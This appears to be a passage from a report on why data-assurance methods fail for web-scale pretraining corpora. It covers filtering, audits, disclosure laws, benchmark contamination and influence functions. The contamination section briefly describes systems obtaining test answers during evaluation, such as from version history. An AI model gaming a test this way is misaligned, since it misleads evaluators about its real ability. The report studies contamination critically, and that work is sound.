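The team then used these two versions of the 2013 snapshot as examples of good and bad text. They computed more than 50 statistics for each, such as average line length, and looked for thresholds that separated the two. This produced 16 candidate filters, and they kept the three that raised the benchmark scores most. Together, these three filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

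This is careful work and a reasonable way to build a capable model, but "quality" here means whatever raises a small model's average score on eight tests. The tests had to give stable results, scores had to improve steadily during training, and the tests had to be easy enough for a small model to do better than chance. None of the steps that led to the punctuation rule involved a hazard, so a safety engineer could not trace the rule to one.

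A filter can change what a model learns about in ways that nobody requested. Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token subset of pages that a classifier rated as educational. They trained the classifier to imitate a language model's ratings of the educational value of 460,000 pages. Models trained on the subset did much better on exam questions, but the selection also reduced the share of text about business, finance and law, and about travel and entertainment. If someone later used such a model to answer questions about tenancy agreements, there would be no record that its developers had considered the effect of reducing the share of legal text.

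The Olmo developers also used benchmarks to set the proportions of the mix. They trained many tiny models on different mixes, fitted a formula that predicted each benchmark result from the proportions, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. The chosen mix gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web does. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced the benchmarks with sets that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure returned a different mix each time. The list of benchmarks is the closest thing this corpus has to a requirements document, and it covers only what the model should be good at.

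The rule for personal information in the academic PDFs is one exception, and looks much more like a dataset requirement. The team decided to keep documents containing sensitive personal details only if they were of a type intended for publication, so a conference paper could list its authors' employers but a bank statement had to be removed. A reviewer could read that rule, disagree with it and check samples against it. The enforcement was weaker, because one language model looked for personal details on the first page of each PDF and another judged the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. Details further into a document could easily get through.

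### How long it would take to read

An English token is about three quarters of a word, so FineWeb's original 15 trillion tokens are about 11.25 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 750 million hours, or 375,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

| Collection | Size | Time for one person to look at all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign team's images, at ten seconds each | 52,000 images | About four weeks |
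| FineWeb, 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | 375,000 years |
| FineWeb, 2026 | 18.5 trillion tokens | About 460,000 years |
| Olmo 3's training mix | 5.93 trillion tokens | About 150,000 years |

Repetition accounts for part of FineWeb's size. Judging by the 4 trillion tokens left after stricter deduplication, one person reading full time would still need about 100,000 years to read the text without near-duplicates. A hundred people reading full time for a year would read less than 0.03% of the published dataset.

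Even a deliberately small corpus is too large for one person to read. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers gave up scale to account for where the text came from. They used three openly licensed sources and stored each piece of the corpus with its source, a language tag for every document and a quality score. The corpus has about 20 billion tokens, which would take one person about 500 years to read.

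### What auditors did and found

Since nobody can read a whole corpus, auditors count things, read samples, or search for something in particular.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers made from one Common Crawl snapshot. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations. Some patents had been through optical character recognition, which makes predictable spelling mistakes. C4 also contained nearly 34 million tokens from American military websites.

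C4 also contains text from benchmark test sets. For several text-generation tasks, such as summarization, between 2% and 25% of the correct answers in the test set appear in C4 word for word. A model trained on C4 could score well on these tests by recalling the answers. This also matters for corpora whose filters developers chose by benchmark score, because a filter could raise the score by keeping pages that contain the test.

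One filter removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, probably to exclude pornography and abuse. It disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Based on the published sizes, it removed about 30 million pages containing 42 billion tokens. Those pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so the filter worked partly as a limit on length. If someone had written "the corpus shall exclude sexually explicit pages" and checked a sample of the removed pages against that sentence, they would probably have noticed that the filter was removing other pages too.

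For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had volunteers judge up to 100 randomly chosen lines from each of 205 corpora in different languages, taken from five large public collections. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences. In CCAligned, a collection of sentences paired with their translations, fewer than half of the sampled sentences were correct in 44 of the 65 languages checked. Some lines were in the wrong language, and others weren't language at all.

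Even volunteers who didn't speak a language could often find these faults with a dictionary and an internet search. The faults had survived because developers judged each collection by how much it improved results on a few tests. CCAligned's developers, for example, tested the translations it produced in six European languages. Nobody checked the languages that had no test. Overall figures would also have hidden the problem. In OSCAR, one of the collections, 98.7% of sentences were correct when Kreutzer and colleagues weighted languages by size, but 87.2% were correct when every language counted equally.

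The volunteers read about 21,000 sentences out of more than 18 billion. A sample that small can be enough to establish a gross fault. If 100 random lines from a corpus contain no correct sentence, one can be 95% confident that less than 3% of its lines contain one. But a small sample is very weak evidence about rare content. Someone who read 3,000 random documents from Olmo 3's web pool and found no instructions for making a weapon could be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 contains them, but the pool could still hold almost ten million such documents.

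Auditors need to search a corpus to find rare content. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents tools that count and search an entire corpus to find its most common phrases, duplicates, personal information or test questions. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that the 2023 paper applied these tools to C4, a mixed text corpus called The Pile, and a collection of captioned images. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual version of FineWeb, as part of the work on a Swiss language model. Most searches took milliseconds, and none took more than two seconds. The paper notes that earlier studies of harmful content relied on small samples. One examined about 1% of Common Crawl's files and estimated that 2–6% of pages contained hate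 speech and about 2% were sexually explicit.

The searches start from a list of words that the user supplies, so finding every page that mentions a conspiracy theory requires knowing its name. The content also changes between crawls, partly because people write pages in the hope that models will learn from them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues give the example of Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million pro-Kremlin articles in 2024.

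### Collections of images

The most serious findings come from image collections. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the makers of LAION-5B, a set of links to five billion captioned images, took it offline in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024, they released a version without the links to the images he had detected. By then, companies had trained widely used image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on the original.

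LAION-5B came with a search tool, which its makers suggested people could use to look for their own pictures and ask for their removal. They had also publicly advised against using the collection in deployed products without careful investigation. The material was in the collection despite the search tool and the warning.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. They found credit cards and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. CommonPool's makers had blurred faces automatically to protect privacy, and in their own evaluation the software found about 90% of faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed faces in at least 100 million images.

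The contents of CommonPool can also vary between users, because its makers distribute a table of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. Some pictures will have moved, changed or disappeared, so two teams that name the same dataset may have trained on different data. The table alone is therefore not enough to keep the training data under version control, as any of the safety methods for narrow components would require.

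### Searchable, inspected and selected

People sometimes call a published corpus transparent without saying whether it is searchable, inspected, or selected against requirements. A corpus is searchable if anyone can look up a phrase or a website in it. It is inspected if people have read a large enough and suitably chosen sample to support a statement about what it contains. It is selected against requirements if its developers first wrote dataset requirements and then chose or checked the documents accordingly. The stop-sign team at least attempted all three.

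Open corpora such as FineWeb and Olmo 3's are searchable, which is far more than most developers offer. However, researchers have inspected only small samples of them, usually for one property at a time. For example, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) studies storytelling in Dolma, the corpus used to train earlier Olmo models, using passages labelled by people, a language model and a purpose-built classifier. It also notes that Dolma contains toxic, explicit and personal text, but does not estimate how much.

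Developers rarely select text by checking it against requirements, apart from isolated rules such as the one for PDFs, or filters they have begun to use to remove dangerous knowledge. Manacá-1B comes closest, since its developers can show that each source has an open licence. But that requirement concerns where text comes from, so a document that meets it can still be false or harmful.

### What developers disclose

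Outsiders can't search the pretraining corpora of most models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measured how much developers reveal about pretraining. Islam and Zaman took 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on disclosure, and applied them to the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families. A language model made the first pass through the documents, and both authors then checked every score.

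The average release met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. The 14 releases with open data and code met between 14 and 18, partly because publishing data and code counts towards the score. The other 27 let people download the model's weights but little else, and they met between one and ten. Of these, 23 gave the size of the corpus, which is the detail least useful to a safety engineer. Five explained adequately how the developers had acquired the data, two gave its breakdown by language, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject.

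The criteria are strict, and a zero can mean that a report gave some information but not enough. Even Olmo 3 met only 17. No release met the criterion on overlap between training data and tests, although Olmo 3's developers put considerable effort into removing test questions.

Newer releases often disclose less about their training data. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Meta listed the sources of the first Llama model's training text and the proportion drawn from each, but its later reports contain no equivalent. A report can also be detailed about some of the data and vague about the rest. *Motif 3* (2026) names more than a dozen public datasets, all from Nvidia's Nemotron series, that supplied about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion tokens. It states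 that the list is not exhaustive but doesn't name the sources of the other 30%, which is nearly four trillion tokens.

All 41 releases come from developers who publish their weights. Companies that sell access to a model and keep its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, have less reason to describe its training data. Penedo and colleagues report that developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. In 2020, OpenAI published the make-up of GPT-3's training data, more than 80% of which came from Common Crawl. Islam and Zaman cite a later study which found that OpenAI's documentation had become clearer about limitations and uses but more opaque about development. They also report renewed declines in the 2025 index overall, with persistent gaps on data and computing power.

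The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, separately from its data rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must describe the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used, and list the most heavily scraped domains, generally the top 10% by volume of content. They must also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and what they did to remove illegal content.

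California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and how the developer cleaned them. The developer must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which is the closest either law comes to making developers trace data to a requirement. AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, where aviation regulators already require far more.

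A safety engineer could use these summaries to learn that a given website was probably in the corpus, but not which of its pages survived the filters, how often the developer repeated them, or whether anybody had looked at them. Both laws mainly serve copyright holders and people worried about their personal data, who reasonably want a list of sources, and a company could fully comply with both without having written any dataset requirements.

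## Why do dataset requirements and coverage not carry over to such a corpus?

Under AMLAS, a team states what the model must do to keep a particular system safe before it writes dataset requirements. Developers of general-purpose models begin pretraining before anyone has decided that, so they would lack this basis for dataset requirements even if they had the resources to check a web-scale corpus against them.

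### Complete for which function?

Coverage is the share of listed conditions that appear in a dataset, so measuring it requires the list as well as the dataset. The stop-sign team's list consists of the viable combinations of six features. A coverage of 60% would be disappointing but useful, because the team could look up the missing combinations and photograph them.

Nobody has written a list of what a pretraining corpus must cover, so its coverage is undefined. This is worse than low coverage, which developers could raise by adding text for the missing items. People can write a list later, but the coverage then depends on whose list they use. Someone who wants help with tenancy disputes would list types of tenancy, notice periods and court procedures, while someone who wants help with detective stories would list none of these. The same corpus could be nearly complete for one of them and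 almost empty for the other. Developers can't merge all such lists in advance, because users keep finding new uses.

Representativeness has the same problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the reference point for a learned component as a joint probability distribution over inputs and outputs. One part of the distribution reflects the intended operating environment and another reflects the function's purpose, and both depend on a well-defined and validated operational design domain (ODD). A chatbot's inputs are the requests people will type. Developers don't know the distribution of these requests before release, but they know it won't resemble a collection of web pages.

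In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) applied this reasoning to general-purpose models early on. She argued that evaluating their safety is "intractable" without a defined operating envelope, because they have so many applications and therefore so many risks. She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose.

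Interviewing users doesn't solve this either. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for Requirements Engineering of Pretrained-Model-Enabled Systems*, point out that engineers usually get requirements this way, but users need some idea of what the system can do. Pretrained models have "ambiguous capability boundaries", so users overestimate some abilities and overlook others.

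One possible solution is to define the domain from the data. Experts normally write an ODD by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building it from recorded samples, by placing a mathematical function around each one and using these functions to mark out the domain. This could work well for an aircraft function with a few measured parameters and good records of normal operation. For a web corpus it would be circular, because the domain would be whatever the corpus contained, and the corpus would cover it perfectly by definition.

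Requirements that exclude content do carry over. "The corpus shall contain no child sexual abuse material" applies whatever the model is for, and a developer can check it, though imperfectly. But meeting such requirements does not show that the remaining text is sufficient for any particular purpose.

### What the corpus does specify

A pretraining corpus does have a precise relationship to one function, predicting text. During pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

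Suppose that 80% of the pages containing a certain sentence about colds finish it correctly, and the other 20% finish it with the myth that antibiotics cure colds. A model that gives these endings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.93. Minimising the loss therefore favours the model that repeats the myth a fifth of the time.

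In the stop-sign data, a wrong label is a defect, and DR3 requires the team to look for such defects in its boxes. In pretraining, the label for a passage is the token that followed it, so every label is correct by definition, even when it completes a myth. A corpus therefore specifies, at most, what text is like, including the advertisements, scams, abuse and confident mistakes that developers don't want a model to imitate.

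Khlaaf distinguishes requirements, which express what people want a system to do, from safety, which concerns the harm a system can cause even when it meets them. A model that perfectly met the requirement "predict this corpus" would be very good at writing fraudulent emails. Khlaaf also notes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns. That makes the data more important, but these data were never chosen to express the wanted behaviour.

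Developers pretrain a model to predict text because it acquires knowledge and skills that way, and they rely on later training to select the behaviour. The corpus is therefore a source of abilities, and the requirements must come from somewhere else.

Text also omits much of what people know about their work. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote paper on software assurance, describes a chemical company that moved its plant's monitoring into a central control room. Control was worse than the company had expected because experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and changes in sound as they walked around. A corpus could contain every manual from that plant but none of the operators' knowledge, or only what Shaw calls its "digital shadow". She also argues that the statistical basis of these models cannot support the hard assurances that safety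 engineering needs. But this argument would apply equally to the stop-sign detector, so it doesn't explain why general-purpose models are a harder case.

### The nine conditions applied to a web corpus

Banks and Ashmore do not expect developers to specify exact behaviour, and write that machine learning is arguably inappropriate for a safety-related function if developers can do so. But their drone has a one-sentence high-level requirement that names four inputs and four possible outputs, and most of their nine conditions on training data rely on such a requirement.

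| Condition on the data | Result for a web corpus | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D1: relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | Fails, no requirement | Nobody has stated a function that a page could serve |
| D2: contain no bias | Fails, no requirement | Bias is a departure from an intended distribution, and there isn't one |
| D3: sufficient | Fails, no requirement | Six trillion tokens may be far too many for one use and too few for another |
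| D4: syntactically correct | Survives | Programs can check character encoding, file structure and duplicate records |
| D4: semantically correct | Fails, scale | Checking what pages mean, or whether an attacker planted them, requires reading them |
| D5: address normal and robustness behaviours | Fails, no requirement | There is no list of faults that the model must handle |
| D6: self-consistent | Fails, no requirement | Pages that contradict each other are all valid examples of text |
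| D7: conform to standards | Survives in part | Standards can cover formats and record-keeping, but none covers the content |
| D8: compatible with the target computer | Survives | Every document becomes tokens from the vocabulary that the model uses in operation |
| D9: verifiable | Fails, both reasons | Nobody could read it all, and a reader would have nothing to check it against |

Whether a dataset should be self-consistent depends on the requirement, which such a corpus lacks. For the drone, contradictory labels exposed a fault in the design. Web pages often disagree about the right dose of a medicine. A developer building a tool for pharmacists would have to resolve the disagreement, whereas a developer of a general-purpose model may want to keep both opinions, and perhaps a deliberately wrong one from a novel.

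The failures from scale are less fundamental, since programs can read a corpus that is too large for people to read. A classifier like the one that rated FineWeb's pages could look for medical errors or planted pages, and a team could check a sample to estimate how many mistakes it makes. But the classifier still needs a criterion, and for D1, D2, D3, D5 and D6 no one can supply one without first deciding what the model is for.

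Banks and Ashmore also list considerations that add confidence but don't directly concern performance, such as where the data came from, who controls them, how much processing they need, and whether an investigator could reconstruct their history after an accident. An open corpus with published code can do well on all of these, and so could a private corpus, though outsiders would have to rely on the developer's account.

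### Test questions in the training data

Hiding the verification data from developers, as AMLAS requires, is not enough to keep it independent of a web-scale corpus, because developers may train a model on a test they have never looked at. Researchers publish a benchmark, other people copy the questions into code repositories and discussions, and a crawler collects the copies. The result is benchmark contamination, in which a score overstates a model's ability because the training data contained information about the answers.

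For the stop-sign detector, an assessor can settle whether the verification images are independent by comparing two sets of files. A web corpus often isn't available for comparison, and searching for copies isn't enough even when it is. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes:

- Direct: the test questions themselves are in the training data, in their original wording or as a paraphrase or translation.
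- Derivative: the documents from which someone wrote the questions are in the training data. A private test of clinical genetics, for example, may draw on published case reports.
- Temporal: the test asks for a prediction, but the event happened before the training data ended, so the model can recall the outcome.
- Distributional: the questions are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. Changing the names or numbers in such questions often makes a model fail.
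- Acquired: the system finds the answers during the test, for example through a web search or in the version history of the files it is working on.

Keeping a test set private is the usual remedy, but it closes only the direct route. Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders apply a related checklist to published evaluations. The coders often disagreed about when an item applied, so the routes may be hard to tell apart in practice.

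Contamination, like completeness, depends on a stated purpose. Angulo and colleagues say that earlier access to information counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Reading a thousand explanations of how to reverse a list would contaminate a test of a model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but it would count as education for a test of programming knowledge.

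### How much contamination changes a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text to which they had added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With up to about ten copies, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum.

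A single copy still measurably lowered the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss on the test problems that models of this kind could reach with unlimited clean training, and nearly all the models that had seen one copy had a lower loss than that. One copy made up about 0.02% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. The estimate is extrapolated from small models, so it is less certain than the measured scores.

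The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. However, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that the effect can survive rewording, so testers can't rely on rewording the questions to detect inflated scores. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, in which the correct answer depended on an arbitrary secret that no model could work out. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks, and compared how the two versions did on the same task.

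Without the secret, models scored about 25%, which is chance. With it, they scored between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points higher, and the gain on paraphrased tasks was almost the same. Singh used much larger models than Schaeffer and colleagues did, with 7 and 31 billion parameters. He taught them the secrets in later training, with 64 examples for each task, and kept the secret the same when the wording changed. Any of these differences could explain why the two results disagree, and neither experiment reproduces how a frontier model is exposed to a test by accident.

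In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's publicly searchable training data for accidental exposure to semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found candidates by comparing text embeddings, then used a language model to judge whether each one was a duplicate. In 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, they found duplicates for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

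The paper calls these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some real duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as different. With 100 candidates for each problem, that error rate would produce at least one false match for almost every problem. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the figures depend on how strict that recheck was. MBPP's result is still plausible, because any programming course would include exercises like its own, such as flattening a nested list.

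The usual methods for removing test questions from training data look for matching text, such as any run of 13 words that also appears in the test. No single published method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had found. They also found that one of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error, which outsiders found only because the data were public.

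To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which about four in every 10,000 examples were artificial duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. That was their estimate of the natural rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions with no duplicates in the training data. In a related experiment, scores on a similar benchmark hardly changed. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how duplicates at that rate can affect scores but doesn't estimate how inflated Olmo 3's published scores are.

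### Detecting contamination from outside

Without access to the corpus, researchers must infer contamination from the model's outputs. Many methods use the probability a model assigns to each token, since text from its training data should get unusually high probabilities. Companies that sell access to models often withhold these probabilities, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that the signal can be weak in modern models even when researchers have them.

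*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a model has memorised a document without using probabilities. The model predicts the next word at a chosen point in the document, then predicts it again with extracts from similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to improve predictions if the document is new to the model and worsen them if the model has memorised it. In one example, extracts corrected 10 predictions and spoiled one in a patent from 2025, which the model could not have seen. In a patent text from the training data, they corrected two and spoiled 11.

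Only about a tenth of positions respond, so the method concentrates on words that the document shares with the extracts. It uses 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, datasets that were in a model's training data scored higher than datasets that were not in about 95% of comparisons. However, the datasets not used in training were newer than the models and may have differed in other ways. The score also measures how closely a dataset resembles the training text, so a high score does not prove that a particular test was present. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial frontier models as mainly exploratory.

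*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning conceals traces of contamination introduced at an earlier stage of training. Lau and colleagues found that their signal largely survived two other kinds of later training, but they did not test reinforcement learning or reasoning models. If an outside test finds no contamination, that is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model was not trained on a benchmark.

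### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models can do software engineering. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Software engineers reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in August 2024.

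OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Engineers had audited the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that did not appear in the task description, and others checked for repairs that the description did not include.

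If those 82 tasks are impossible without inside information, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

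To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns for each task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much of each score it explains.

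Withholding the test questions would not have solved the problem, because the projects' code, discussions and release notes are public, and a developer would choose that material to teach a model programming. The "edit_only" case fits Angulo and colleagues' derivative route, since the model could have learned the name from release notes without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which its method found fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

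### Breadth as a requirement

A defender of web-scale training could answer that breadth is the requirement. The stop-sign team has to worry about unlisted conditions because its 52,000 images contain so few of them. Something that appears once in every billion tokens would appear about 5,900 times in Olmo 3's training mix. On this view, if the data contain nearly everything, nobody needs to list conditions such as half-hidden signs in heavy rain at night.

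The best evidence comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a comparison between CLIP and a conventional network trained on ImageNet that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. As the test datasets differed more from ImageNet, the conventional network got much worse while CLIP stayed fairly accurate. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the number of images, the use of captions and the loss function as explanations, and attributed most of CLIP's advantage to its training distribution.

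CLIP might have done well only because its training data included pictures like the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's images do. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy, so resemblance alone can't explain the result. The evidence that resemblance matters is stronger in medical imaging. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) found that diverse training data made models better at reconstructing unfamiliar kinds of scan, and that the improvement correlated with how similar the training data had become to the test scans.

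Broad training data makes unforeseen conditions rarer, which counts in favour of a model trained on it when a safety engineer assesses it. But these studies could measure robustness only because they had a task and a set of correct answers. Broad data may contain 5,900 mentions of a rare drug interaction and no example of the right advice about it. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on texts that resembled the test questions but didn't duplicate them did not raise scores, which suggests that material on the right subject is often not enough.

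Broader training data also reduces safety when the hazard is something a model can do. A stop-sign detector is dangerous when it misses a sign, whereas a general-purpose model can be dangerous because it can explain how to make a weapon, and a broader corpus makes it more likely to have that ability.

The requirement "the corpus shall be broad" has the same weakness as the word "sufficient", which the SMIRK team deleted because nobody could check it. Developers could instead require something specific, such as a minimum amount of verified text for each language or legal system they intend to support. They could check this requirement, and it would have exposed the collections in which Kreutzer and colleagues found languages without a single correct sentence. Because it lists conditions, it would also be the start of a written operating domain.

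### Stating the use afterwards

Developers can also leave pretraining as it is and have someone specify the use later. Khlaaf proposes this for general-purpose models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She outlines an ODD with categories for the application, the people involved, how information enters and leaves the system, legally protected characteristics, and the assets at risk. Her list of application areas has 17 entries, from arts to security, and she asks for a separate assessment even where two areas share a risk, because the risk's causes and consequences may differ between them.

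The corpus has no reference point for measuring coverage, but a specific use can provide one. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters can list the kinds of letter, patient and error that matter, then measure how well its own test data covers them. If the corpus is open, the hospital can also search it for each item on the list.

Developers can't choose training data to suit a use that someone specifies only after training. If the hospital finds only a handful of documents about a certain condition, it has a reason to test the model on that condition, but it can't add documents to a corpus that somebody else has already used. Finding a thousand documents wouldn't show that the model learned the right thing from them either. When the corpus is private, the hospital has to rely on documentation such as model cards. Jin and colleagues note that these may claim strong performance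 on question answering without mentioning how the model handles medical jargon. The developer may also update the model, and each update can change its behaviour in ways the hospital did not assess.

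## Can a large model's behaviour be traced back to its training documents?

In conventional software, an engineer who finds a fault can follow recorded links from the behaviour to the code behind it, and from the code to a requirement. Nobody records such links while a general-purpose model trains. Data attribution is an attempt to reconstruct them afterwards by estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. For example, if a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, its developers would like to find the training documents responsible.

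Attribution methods establish different things, which are easily confused. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, a search can show that a page with that dose is in the corpus, and a similarity measure can show that a page resembles the chatbot's answer. Neither shows that the page caused the answer, meaning that a model trained without it would have answered differently.

### Finding the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether text appears anywhere in the training data of several open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest of these models has 32 billion weights and was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

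The system finds every stretch of a model's response that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about 23 for an average response of 458 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. The search took only 4.46 seconds per response on average because the index is alphabetical, so the system can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

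Finding training documents that share wording with a model's response helps users check facts. If a response includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a page with the same words and judge its source. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the response, or even as supporting evidence for it. A language model rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

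Exact matching can also fail when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with renamed variables. The system matched passages of seven tokens well, but did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

### Estimating what a document changed

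The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model twice, once with the document and once without it. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), the two runs have to be identical to the last bit until the tested passage, which is 194 tokens long, appears at step 200 of 9,536. Testing each document this way requires a full training run, and a corpus has billions of documents.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a training example z on a measured behaviour f as:

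I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the trained model's weights.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss changes with each weight, so −∇L is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, enlarges the push in directions where the rest of the data barely resist it, and shrinks it where they hold the weights in place.
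- f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to the wrong dose. ∇f lists how f changes with each weight, and multiplying by it turns the shift in the weights into a shift in the behaviour.

Adding one more copy of z to a training set of N examples should change f by about I(z)/N, and removing a copy should change it by about −I(z)/N.

A model with a single weight θ and the loss ½(θ − z)² learns the average of its data, and its H is 1. If 100 examples have an average of 5 and someone adds an example with the value 15, the gradient is 5 − 15 = −10, so the formula predicts that the weight will rise by 10/100 = 0.1. The new average is 515/101, a rise of about 0.099, so the estimate is about 1% too high.

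Language models do not meet the assumptions behind this calculation. The formula requires training to end at a single lowest point of the loss, but many different sets of weights can fit the same data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss has finished falling. H may then have no inverse. To make the calculation possible, Grosse and colleagues replace H with a related matrix with no negative curvature and add a small constant called damping. The formula then instead estimates how the finished model would shift if it learned the example a little better while its weights and its other outputs stayed close to their current values. They expect this estimate to miss larger changes during training, such as a model reorganising its internal representations.

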